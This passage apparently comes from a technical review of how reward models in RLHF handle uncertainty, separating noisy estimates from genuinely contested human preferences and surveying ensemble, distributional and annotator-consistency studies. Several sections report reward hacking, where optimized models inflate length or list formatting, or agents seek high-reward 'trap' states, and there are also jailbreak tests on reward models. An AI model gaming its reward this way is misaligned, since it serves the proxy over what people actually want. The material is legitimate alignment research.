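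The researchers also flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between human judges, who typically agree on only 60% to 75% of comparisons. With these labels the ensembles' advantage grew to as much as 75%, although the mean rule now over-optimized. But a flipped label is always a mistake here, because the gold model gives every answer a definite score. Random flips reduce a clearly better answer's lead to about 1.1 but leave it ahead, so with enough data a reward model still learns the right order. Disagreement between people who hold different values doesn't work like this. The experiment shows that ensembles cope well with noise around settled verdicts, but it doesn't test them on unsettled ones.

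Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human preferences for two of their three tasks and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They trained a language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes and turned each result into five reward models. The 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on familiar data. But when two models from different original training runs scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time.

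An ensemble of reward models works better when its members differ more. On a task of summarizing online posts, a model optimized against a single reward model beat the unoptimized model in 85.3% of cases. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared an original training run, and to 90% with one whose members came from different runs.

Some errors survived because every member of the ensemble made them. Reinforcement learning against the ensemble raised the share of list-style answers from roughly 8% in the human data to about 50%, and doubled the length of summaries. The members all scored these changes as improvements, so there was no disagreement to penalize. Agreement within an ensemble is therefore only weak evidence that its estimate is accurate, and it doesn't show whether people have a settled verdict.

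Eisenstein and colleagues also found that the reward models in an ensemble can appear to disagree when they don't. One model might score two answers 5 and 3, and another might score them 1 and −1. Both predict exactly the same choices under the Bradley-Terry formula, but the variance between their scores is large. They removed this effect by adding a training term that pulls the sum of each pair's scores toward zero.

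### What RewardUQ takes uncertainty to be about

By 2026 there were many alternatives to full ensembles, and *RewardUQ* compared four of the most common kinds. Two are ensembles whose members share most of one model, which saves compute. Another switches off random parts of a model and measures how much the score changes. The last calculates an estimate of the uncertainty from the model's final layer. Each produces a score and a margin on either side of it. No method was consistently best, and starting from a model that developers had already tuned to score answers often mattered more than the choice of method. Larger models tended to be overconfident.

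The ETH Zurich researchers explicitly assume that a fixed reward function lies behind people's choices and that all remaining variation is random noise in the labels. Under this assumption a reward model has no aleatoric uncertainty, so the margins measure only a lack of data. The method separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty in theory, but gives an optimizer only the epistemic part. If people split evenly between two readings, a model that is perfect by this standard gives the two corresponding answers the same score with a tiny margin.

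One of the measures in *RewardUQ* does react to an even split. It counts a prediction as confident only if the margins around the two scores don't overlap. An even split gives equal scores, whose margins overlap however small they are, so the prediction never becomes confident. But the same would be true of two equally good answers, and a pair with too little data looks the same until more is collected.

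### One filter for both kinds of uncertainty

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, takes human disagreement into account directly. The method keeps five estimates of each action's value and measures their disagreement, σm. It also collects several people's ratings of the action and measures how much they vary, σh. It then scores the action by

score = μ / (1 + λ(ασm + βσh))

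where μ is the average estimate and the designer chooses λ, α and β (a different β from the one above). In the experiments α and β were both ½, so one unit of model disagreement lowers the score as much as one unit of human disagreement.

Suppose μ is 10 and λ is 1. An action with σm = 6 and σh = 0 scores 2.5, and so does an action with σm = 0 and σh = 6, so the filter doesn't distinguish them at this point. But it measures σm and σh separately. If more experience reduces σm from 6 to 1, the first action's score rises to 6.7. The second stays at 2.5 as long as people keep disagreeing, because σh is a standard deviation, not a standard error. Singha's filter therefore becomes less cautious as a noisy estimate improves but stays cautious about a contested one, as the earlier comparison of N and U suggested it should.

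The filter fails for actions with negative values. An action with μ = −10 and σh = 6 scores −2.5, so it ranks above an action that everyone agrees is worth −5. Singha's proof that uncertainty always lowers the score applies only to positive μ.

The tests used three simulated annotators instead of people. They rated the actions of an agent moving around a grid, where "trap" squares gave a high visible reward but counted as bad under a hidden true reward. One annotator gave steady ratings close to the truth, another found the traps moderately appealing, and the third rated them almost at random. On a 10 × 10 grid, an ordinary learning agent visited traps 4,289.5 times on average in its last 100 episodes, while Singha's agent visited them 274 times, a drop of 93.6%. Another of Singha's tables gives 141 and 10 visits for the same grid size, so the proportional drop is more informative than the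 counts.

A further test removed parts of the method one at a time.

| Version | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 16.2 |
| Measures both uncertainties but doesn't discount | 13.5 |
| Discounts for human disagreement only | 9 |
| Discounts for model disagreement only | 4 |
| Discounts for both | 0 |

Measuring uncertainty helped little until the agent acted on it, and the two measurements worked best together. But every square had a true value, so an annotator who liked a trap was wrong. Human disagreement was therefore a sign of error, as in the experiments of Coste and colleagues. The results don't show how well the filter handles an action that people disagree about because its value is unsettled.

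### Learning a spread of values

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies "hidden context", which is anything that affects people's judgments but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the judge is, which instructions the judge followed, or the judge's mood that day. The paper proves that, with hidden context, ordinary Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that a person prefers the answer to another one. Borda count is also a voting rule, so judges can gain by misreporting their preferences, as voters can in other elections.

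Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Suppose that information about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, is worth 10 points to the 20% of students with low incomes and −1 point to the other 80%, who find it annoying. Including it is worth 1.2 points on average. But 80% of students choose the answer without it, so the reward model scores that answer 1.4 higher. Even with unlimited pairwise choices, no method can always recover the average value, because the choices don't show how much people care.

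Distributional preference learning predicts a spread of values for each answer instead of a single score. One version predicts a mean and a variance, and another assigns probabilities to a fixed list of values. Choices can reveal a spread if people compare the answer with several others. For example, everyone picks the familiar option, worth 5, over an option worth 3, but picks an option worth 10 over it. U, worth 14 or 2, wins half the time against both. A spread of values fits that pattern, but no single score does. An even split in one comparison could mean either a contested option or a tie, and comparisons with more options can sometimes show which.

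Siththaranjan and colleagues say they aren't modeling uncertainty from limited data, and that the spread may remain even with infinite data. Their method therefore targets the aleatoric part and ignores the epistemic part. But the aleatoric part includes more than unsettled verdicts. For example, one of their hidden contexts is random variation in a judge's ratings around a fixed value. The aleatoric part also covers cases like the chatbot's, where the problem would disappear if the chatbot had each student's income.

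They tested the method on human comparisons of answers. In half of the comparisons, judges chose the more helpful answer, and in the other half, the less harmful one. The data given to the reward model didn't show which question the judges had answered. The researchers then gave the model pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, and counted how often it scored the harmful answer higher. For harmless prompts, they measured how often it gave the higher score to the answer people had judged more helpful. The cautious versions scored each answer by the 1st percentile of its predicted distribution of scores.

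| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of values, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| List of values, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

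Predicting a spread made the models slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks unless they used the spread cautiously. The best cautious version cut the standard model's failure rate almost in half, but its agreement on helpfulness fell by 2 points. The model trained only on harmlessness was much safer still, but it judged helpfulness no better than chance.

For a normal distribution, the 1st percentile is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations. This has the same form as the lower-bound rule for noisy estimates, except that the standard deviation doesn't shrink as data accumulate. That makes it better suited to unsettled verdicts, but a normal distribution fits them poorly. U is worth 14 on one reading and 2 on the other, so its normal distribution has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 6. The 1st percentile is about −6, far below either value. A list of values can put half of the probability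 on 14 and half on 2, so its 1st percentile is 2, the same as under the worst-reading rule. This may be part of why the list did better in the test.

The test still used a fairly easy kind of disagreement. Most people would agree that a chatbot shouldn't help with a dangerous request, even if the harmful answer is more "helpful" in a narrow sense. The spread came from mixing answers to two different questions, and people had a settled verdict once they were asked both questions.

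### Two peaks and one number

Later work describes the spread in more detail. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Diffusion Reward Models* that methods based on a normal distribution can show only one peak, while human preferences often have several. Their model generates many possible scores for each answer, using the process by which image generators turn random noise into pictures. When checked against repeated human ratings, its scores formed more distinct peaks as the judges disagreed more.

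Even so, two peaks don't always mean two groups who disagree. When their data contain only choices, Wang and colleagues give each pair of answers two target scores a fixed distance apart, centered on zero, and the chosen answer gets the higher one. If people choose at random between two equally good answers, each answer gets the high score half the time and the low score otherwise, which would also tend to produce two peaks. For ordinary training, Wang and colleagues average the generated scores. They also tried a lower confidence bound, which improved some of the model's decisions but doesn't distinguish disagreement from a lack of data.

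In *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning*, Hudson, Charlin and Frejinger (2026) give the optimizer the whole distribution of preferences. In a simulated ride-sharing service, this reduced unpleasant surprises after decisions by a factor of up to 25 compared with the best existing cautious methods. The distribution describes how preferences vary between people and situations, so the optimizer is again cautious because of that variation, not because of a shortage of data.

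Other recent work does not separate the two reasons. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses one predicted distribution both to represent disagreement among judges and, through its width, to measure the model's confidence. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accepts that some tasks may have no single correct preference, but its list of practical problems puts annotators who "make mistakes or disagree" under the single heading of label noise.

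Systems in other fields keep the two parts separate. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a program that reads emotions from photographs of faces. It marks a face "defer" if people would disagree about the emotion and "reject" if the image is unlike its training data. The separation is imperfect, because the measure meant to detect unfamiliar images had a correlation of 0.59 with human disagreement, compared with 0.66 for the measure meant to detect disagreement.

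*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports that changing how a model learns to estimate aleatoric uncertainty barely affected its estimates of epistemic uncertainty. The aleatoric estimates were best when the training data recorded how much annotators disagreed. Reward models could learn from similar records if developers had several people judge the same pair. An optimizer would then have a separate estimate of each kind of uncertainty and a reason to act differently on each. But disagreement doesn't always mean that a question is unsettled, since people may disagree about a blurry face even when there is a settled fact about it.

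### Can an optimizer recognize a hard choice?

The philosopher Kangyu Wang argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that current AI agents can't identify incomparable options, because of how developers design them. An agent with several objectives usually combines them into a weighted sum, as the planning software in a self-driving car does with safety, comfort and progress. Each option then has a single score, and as explained earlier, single scores can't show that two options are incomparable.

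Some systems instead use Pareto optimization, which keeps every option that no other option beats on all objectives. Kangyu Wang objects that this keeps options in easy choices as well as hard ones. If an agent cares about preventing genocide and about eating cake, "prevent a genocide" and "eat a slice of cake" are both kept, since each is better on one objective. Two options that are exactly equally good can both be kept too.

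Measuring an agent's indecision doesn't show whether values are unknown or unsettled. An agent that gives two actions a 50% chance each may lack information or consider them equal. Data on people's choices don't settle the question either, because they don't show whether someone was forced to pick or formed the preference only while deciding. A chatbot can say that a choice is hard, but on Kangyu Wang's account it is then predicting what people would say, not weighing the options itself. Developers could in principle train it on examples that people have labeled as incomparable, but most people would struggle to distinguish "incomparable" from "equal" and "unsure", and a small group of experts wouldn't be representative.

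This argument is convincing for any agent that ends by ranking options by one number. It is less convincing as a limit on what an agent can learn, because distributional preference learning can detect that an answer is contested before reducing its distribution of scores to a single number.

Kangyu Wang's own proposal is an ensemble with a different purpose. Each member gives the objectives slightly different weights, all of them permissible, and the agent has a preference only if every member agrees. In the earlier example of the two charities, a member that gives the arts a weight of 0.4 favors the homelessness donation, and one that uses 0.6 favors the arts donation, so the agent classes the choice as hard. If the arts donation did 21 units of good instead of 20, the members would still disagree, so the agent passes the small-improvement test. Robust optimization, a standard technique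 that plans for the worst weights in some range, also considers many sets of weights, but it assumes that one set is correct and that the designer doesn't know which.

Here the members disagree because of their weights, so more data doesn't reduce their disagreement as it would in an ordinary ensemble. The proposal targets unsettled verdicts and assumes each member's estimates are correct. If the estimate of 20 units were wrong, the members might disagree about an easy choice or agree about a hard one. A designer could therefore train several models for each set of weights. Disagreement between models with the same weights would measure estimation error and shrink with data, while disagreement between sets of weights would remain. Kangyu Wang hasn't tested the proposal and expects it to be slower and more expensive than an ordinary agent. Someone would also have to decide which weights are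 permissible, and a pool of pairwise choices doesn't contain that information.

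## Can data show which kind of caution a case calls for?

Five annotators compare two answers, and three of them prefer answer A. If the five are a random sample, the share of all annotators who would prefer A could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Then 500 annotators compare the same answers, and 300 prefer A. The estimated share is now 60%, give or take about 4 points. An optimizer has little left to learn about the share, but about 40% of annotators still prefer B.

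Disagreement that remains after 500 labels may come from an unsettled verdict, but several other causes can also make disagreement or error persist, however many labels are collected.

### Other reasons why disagreement persists

Many annotators may make the same mistake. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that longer answers look more helpful and that people sometimes prefer a fluent wrong answer. It recommends fact-checking and expert labels, since more labels from the same people would repeat the mistake. Disagreement is also common on questions that have a right answer. In *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020), crowd workers judged sentences that leave an action unstated, such as "I started a new book", which implies reading. They often disagreed, although typically only one label was correct.

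People may disagree because a question leaves out something they need to know. Some people say Malaysia became independent in 1957, when the Federation of Malaya did, and others say 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that both answers can be acceptable. Naming the event in the question would remove the disagreement about the date, though people might still argue about which event counts as independence.

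A near-even split in a survey may also come from two groups with settled views, rather than from general indecision. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported continued privileges for the Bumiputera (Malays and indigenous peoples) and 48% preferred equal treatment. But 73% of Malay respondents supported the privileges, and 65% of respondents from East Malaysia supported equal treatment. An optimizer that serves one person can ask which view that person holds, but one that acts for the whole country faces a conflict between people who know what they want.

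The reward model may also be too simple for the verdicts, like the straight line fitted to answer lengths. A model that gives each feature of a kidney patient a fixed number of points can't represent someone who considers drinking only when two patients are about the same age, so that person's choices will look inconsistent under the model. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), which reports interviews with 20 people about kidney allocation, warns that models can lose accuracy when they miss how people decide.

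Finally, the same behavior can fit several accounts of what a person values. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann split any account of a person's behavior into a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and may make mistakes. Suppose someone always orders tea. They might want tea and choose well, hate tea and always do the opposite of what they want, or want nothing and order tea by reflex. All three accounts predict the same orders, so observing more orders won't show which is right.

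Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest account of a person's behavior doesn't reveal what they want, because some absurd accounts are almost as simple as the simplest one that fits. A realistic account, which has to describe all of a person's biases, is probably more complicated. Choosing it therefore takes assumptions about how people's wants lead to actions, and the behavior itself can't supply those assumptions. Yet a tea drinker may have a perfectly settled liking for tea even though their behavior leaves it unclear what they want.

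### What studies of annotators have found

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether disagreement among raters was just noise. They took 500 pairs of sentences from five existing data sets and asked 50 people per pair to rate, on a slider, how likely the second sentence was to be true if the first was. After removing unreliable raters and unusable ratings, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

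If raters were all estimating one true answer with random error, their ratings for a pair should form a single bell curve. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted both a single curve and a mixture of several curves to most of the ratings, then checked which better predicted 10 ratings they had set aside. Most pairs needed only one curve, but 20% had a second cluster with more than a fifth of the weight. The extra clusters generally helped to predict the new ratings, so they weren't caused by a small sample. In one case, people disagreed about whether "swatting" something is necessarily forceful. Each rater saw a pair only once, though, so the clusters don't show whether two groups used the word differently or individual raters were undecided.

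In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets of the kind used to train reward models. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored both answers in each of 12,000 pairs. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, leaving out pairs where everyone saw at most a slight difference. 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. The researchers read a sample of these pairs to work out why. The table shows some of the ten causes they found. A pair can have more than one.

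| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect annotators' individual tastes, not mistakes. The causes they identify also matter for caution. If a request is unclear, the optimizer can ask what the user meant. If an answer contains an error, people would agree once someone pointed it out. Someone who dislikes long answers may have a firm preference. Each of these causes can produce disagreement even when no verdict is unsettled, though an unsettled verdict might also be present in any of these cases. The three researchers who sorted the examples by cause agreed only moderately.

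### Patterns to look for

Changing something and asking people again gives better evidence. The table shows what to expect from a pair that splits people evenly, if the split has only one cause.

| Cause | Same person, asked again | After people get more facts | After a slight improvement to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups with settled views | Same answer | Same answers | Little change |
| Missing information | Depends on the person's guess | People agree | Little change |
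| A tie | Answer varies | Answers vary | Nearly everyone picks A |
| Careless labeling | Answer varies | Answers vary | Answers vary |
| Unsettled verdict | Answer varies | Answers vary | Answers vary |

Careless labeling and unsettled verdicts have identical rows. However, careless people also slip on easy questions, so a good study includes some.

### Learning curves and missing facts

A learning curve is the easiest test, because developers can often run it on labels they already have. They train a reward model on increasing amounts of the data and measure its errors on comparisons it hasn't seen. If the errors are still falling, lack of data explains at least part of the doubt. If they have leveled off, more of the same data won't help, but any of the causes in the table could be responsible. For example, when people split 60–40 on a pair, even a perfect model predicts an individual's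 choice only 60% of the time.

The choice of measure can also mislead. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, and two separate panels each vote on the pair. Panels of five reach the same majority verdict 57% of the time, and panels of 500 almost always do. A graph of agreement against panel size would make the question look increasingly settled, although 40% of people prefer B throughout. Published figures often don't show how agreement changes with the number of raters. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) notes that earlier work generally reported how often single raters agree, such as 73–77% for text summaries and 60% for music.

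To check whether a model is too simple, developers can try different kinds of model on the same data. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, used data from 132 people who each made 40 choices between two fictional patients competing for one kidney. They trained on 30 choices per person and tested on the other 10. A small neural network predicted 76.6% of the test choices, a decision tree 77.6%, and the best of four fine-tuned language models 76.7%. Because such different methods reached nearly the same accuracy, the limit probably lies in the data. But the inputs described only the patients, not the person choosing, so differences between people may account for many of the errors.

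Giving people more facts is a direct way to test whether they disagree because they lack information, but it can also increase disagreement. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski expected people to agree more when they saw more context. Instead, the variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for single words to 0.41 for whole sentences and 0.56 for full paragraphs. For example, people mostly agreed that "boating" may or may not involve picnicking, but after reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, some decided that it didn't. The researchers call this part of their work exploratory, since longer texts are also harder to read carefully. Still, disagreement that remains after people see more context doesn't show that a verdict is unsettled, because the context may have given them new things to disagree about.

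### Asking the same person again

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked the same people which patient should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, with 82 participants, six comparisons appeared twice in every session. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the order of their features to make the repeated comparisons harder to recognize. They measured consistency as how often a participant chose the patient they favored more often in that comparison.

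| Comparison | How the choices split | Average consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Three easy ones | More than 99% to less than 1% | 99.0–99.6% |
| Hard | 72% to 28% | 87.9% |
| Hard | 63% to 37% | 85.8% |
| Hard | 53% to 47% | 86.4% |

Most of the disagreement behind the 53–47 split came from people with fairly stable, opposite views. Participants' average consistency was 86.4%, whereas someone who tossed a coin 20 times would average about 59%. Even if everyone else was perfectly consistent, no more than about a third of the participants could have been choosing at random. The remaining inconsistency was probably not carelessness, since the same people almost never wavered on the easy comparisons. They also rarely misclicked. A window asked them to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials.

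A larger study suggests that people answer less consistently when a choice involves trade-offs. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people, over three to five sessions, to choose between patients described by eight features. On average, people changed their answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven features favored one patient and one favored the other, and less consistent when the features split evenly. People whose choices reflected more features were also less consistent, as we would expect if they had no fixed way to weigh those features.

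Repeating a question can't by itself show why an answer changed. In that study, some participants relied on fewer features over time, which might be because they had reflected or because they wanted to finish sooner. Others changed in ways that looked random. A stable answer is also ambiguous, because a torn person may remember their last answer and repeat it.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) tried to sort such changes by cause in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. In PRISM, a data set of people's ratings of chatbot answers, they found 44 cases where someone had given identical answers ratings at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They attributed 57% of these to people having no real preference. For example, one person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. An optimizer needn't be cautious about such cases, since hardly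 anyone minds which greeting they get.

They attributed another 32% to preferences that people construct when asked. One person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Of their categories, this one is closest to an unsettled verdict. But the percentages cover only ratings that changed, and the sorting depended on the researchers' judgment of what each question could reasonably mean.

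Removing inconsistent annotators, a common response to noise, can also change the majority's judgment. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower than the other half. Filtering out the most inconsistent people reversed the majority's judgment on 18.6% of prompts. If some of those people were inconsistent because they were torn, the filter would also make contested questions look settled.

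Consistency tests also miss disagreements about what the instructions mean. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass, as will someone who always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive", so repeating the question won't reveal that they disagree.

### Letting people decline to choose

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* argues that annotators who provide preference data must pick a winner even between incomparable answers, so when someone who is torn reverses a choice, the reversal looks like a mistake.

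This is somewhat too sweeping as a description of current data. MultiPref lets annotators call a tie, and the annotators in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) could answer "about the same". But a tie is also the wrong label for someone who is torn. Developers also tend to discard the weak or contested answers where torn people would show up. In the memory study, ten people repeated their comparisons after three days and favored the same side in 68% of 75 cases. Because "slightly better" judgments were less reliable, the researchers tested their models only on "much better" ones. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out examples with high disagreement.

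A reasonable defense of forced choice is that if someone picks A in 75% of contexts, developers can treat this as a weak preference for A and train on it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this defense for people who weigh real considerations differently from day to day, but they point out that the same 75% could come from a person with no preference, or from a habit such as favoring the answer on the left.

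The obvious improvement is to let people say that they can't choose. Dickerson and colleagues looked at kidney choices where people could opt for a coin toss, and found that some people did so in nearly every scenario. But some may toss a coin because they think the patients are equally deserving, and others because they don't want to be responsible for a stranger's death. The researchers also tried options such as "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information", though only on language models. Offering people such options together with "I can't compare them" would help to separate a tie, missing information and an unsettled verdict. Annotators would need training to use the options consistently.

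Chua and colleagues dropped the forced choice in another way. Twenty Malaysians judged whether each of three answers to a question was acceptable, with three people judging each question. On 79% of 107 questions, a majority accepted more than one answer. The researchers take this as evidence that people hold several valid points of view, which researchers usually miss by looking for a single winner. But participants accepted 65% of all answers. If each had accepted any answer with that probability, whatever it said, a majority would have accepted more than one on about 80% of questions. The 79% therefore shows mainly that people accept answers readily when they don't have to choose. It also doesn't show whether they could rank the answers they accepted.

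### Improving one option slightly

A slight improvement should break a tie but leave a torn person torn. The comparison that split Boerstler's participants 53–47 would be a good place to test this. Patient A would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited longer. Patient B would gain 20 years and could work more hours, but was obese. Researchers could give A an eleventh year. They would first check that participants prefer the improved A to the original, to confirm that the extra year matters to them. Then they would compare the improved A with B.

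The test works only within one person, because in a group with opposite settled views the split would also barely move. Noise is another problem. If a participant's judgment of each patient varies by the equivalent of three years from day to day, one extra year won't reliably break even an exact tie. Researchers could measure this variation by comparing patients who differ in only one respect, since those comparisons involve no trade-off. If a participant reliably notices a one-year difference there but still wavers between B and the improved A, noise is a poor explanation and an unsettled verdict is more likely, though the participant might also be unsure of some fact, such as how waiting affects a patient's health.

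### Deliberation

The last test is to let people think, read and talk before answering again. If a single group then agrees, researchers can't tell whether the process uncovered an answer that already existed or created one. To find out, they would need several groups, each given a different but fair selection of arguments, much like Armstrong's hundred simulated courses in population ethics.

If all the groups reach the same view, their earlier disagreement was probably estimation error. If each group agrees internally but the groups reach different views, the result probably depended on the arguments people heard or who was in their group. If people remain divided within every group, asking them individually should show whether they hold firm views or are still torn. Any of these results can mislead. People may conform to a confident speaker, and groups recruited from the same place may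 agree because of a shared bias, which can be mistaken for discovering the answer. Too little time can make a question seem unsettled when another week of thought would have settled it.

### Can language models recognize an undetermined question?

Developers increasingly use language models as judges in place of people. If the models always give a definite answer, their labels will lack the evidence that these tests need. In the kidney study, people went against the majority's choice in 17% of responses, while eight language models did so in between 0.2% and 6%. Even after Dickerson and colleagues trained four models on choices that included coin tosses, more than 60% of the models' coin tosses came in cases where the person had made a choice, and the models missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had tossed a coin.

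Hosseini and colleagues examined the problem more systematically in August 2026, testing four models released in 2025. Newer models may do better. In one task, the models saw a person's ranking of 50 items and had to say which of two bundles the person would prefer. Sometimes the ranking settles this, because one bundle is better item by item. But if one bundle contains the person's 1st and 40th choices and the other contains the 2nd and 3rd, the ranking leaves the question open. With complete rankings, all four models answered every settled question correctly. On the open questions, three models never recognized that the ranking didn't determine the answer, and GPT-5.2 recognized it only 17% of the time. They nearly always chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even when that bundle had one item and the other had more than 20. The person may well have a view about the bundles, so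 this is an unknown verdict, and the right response is to ask.

Another task gave the models 150 pairwise preferences among 100 items. A model had to say whether the person preferred one item to another, which can be inferred only if a chain of stated preferences connects the two. The table shows the share of correct answers with and without a multiple-choice option for "not enough information".

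| Model | Open question, no option | Open question, with option | Settled question, no option | Settled question, with option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 100% | 17% | Below 17% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% | 100% | 23% | Below 23% |

The option fixed every model's answers to the open questions. But Claude, which had previously answered every settled question correctly, now chose the option for two-thirds of them. The two OpenAI models did well on open questions partly because they gave up too soon. They often failed to find a chain that existed and reported that nothing followed. An annotator who says "I can't tell" may likewise have missed something, so a study that offers this answer should include questions whose answers are known.

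Hosseini and colleagues also tested problems that no further information about preferences can solve. For example, the task might be to match two groups so that no two people would both be at least as happy with each other as with their assigned partners. When people rank some partners equally, such a matching may not exist, even if everyone's preferences are fully known. This difficulty resembles an unsettled verdict because complete information doesn't remove it, but it isn't quite one, since "no such matching exists" is a definite answer.

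Different remedies helped with the two kinds of problem. Clearer prompts helped the models notice missing information but didn't improve their reasoning about impossible matchings. Letting the models write and run code helped with the matchings, at least in small groups. On the open questions about bundles, the programs were always wrong because the models wrote their assumption about what the person wanted into the code.
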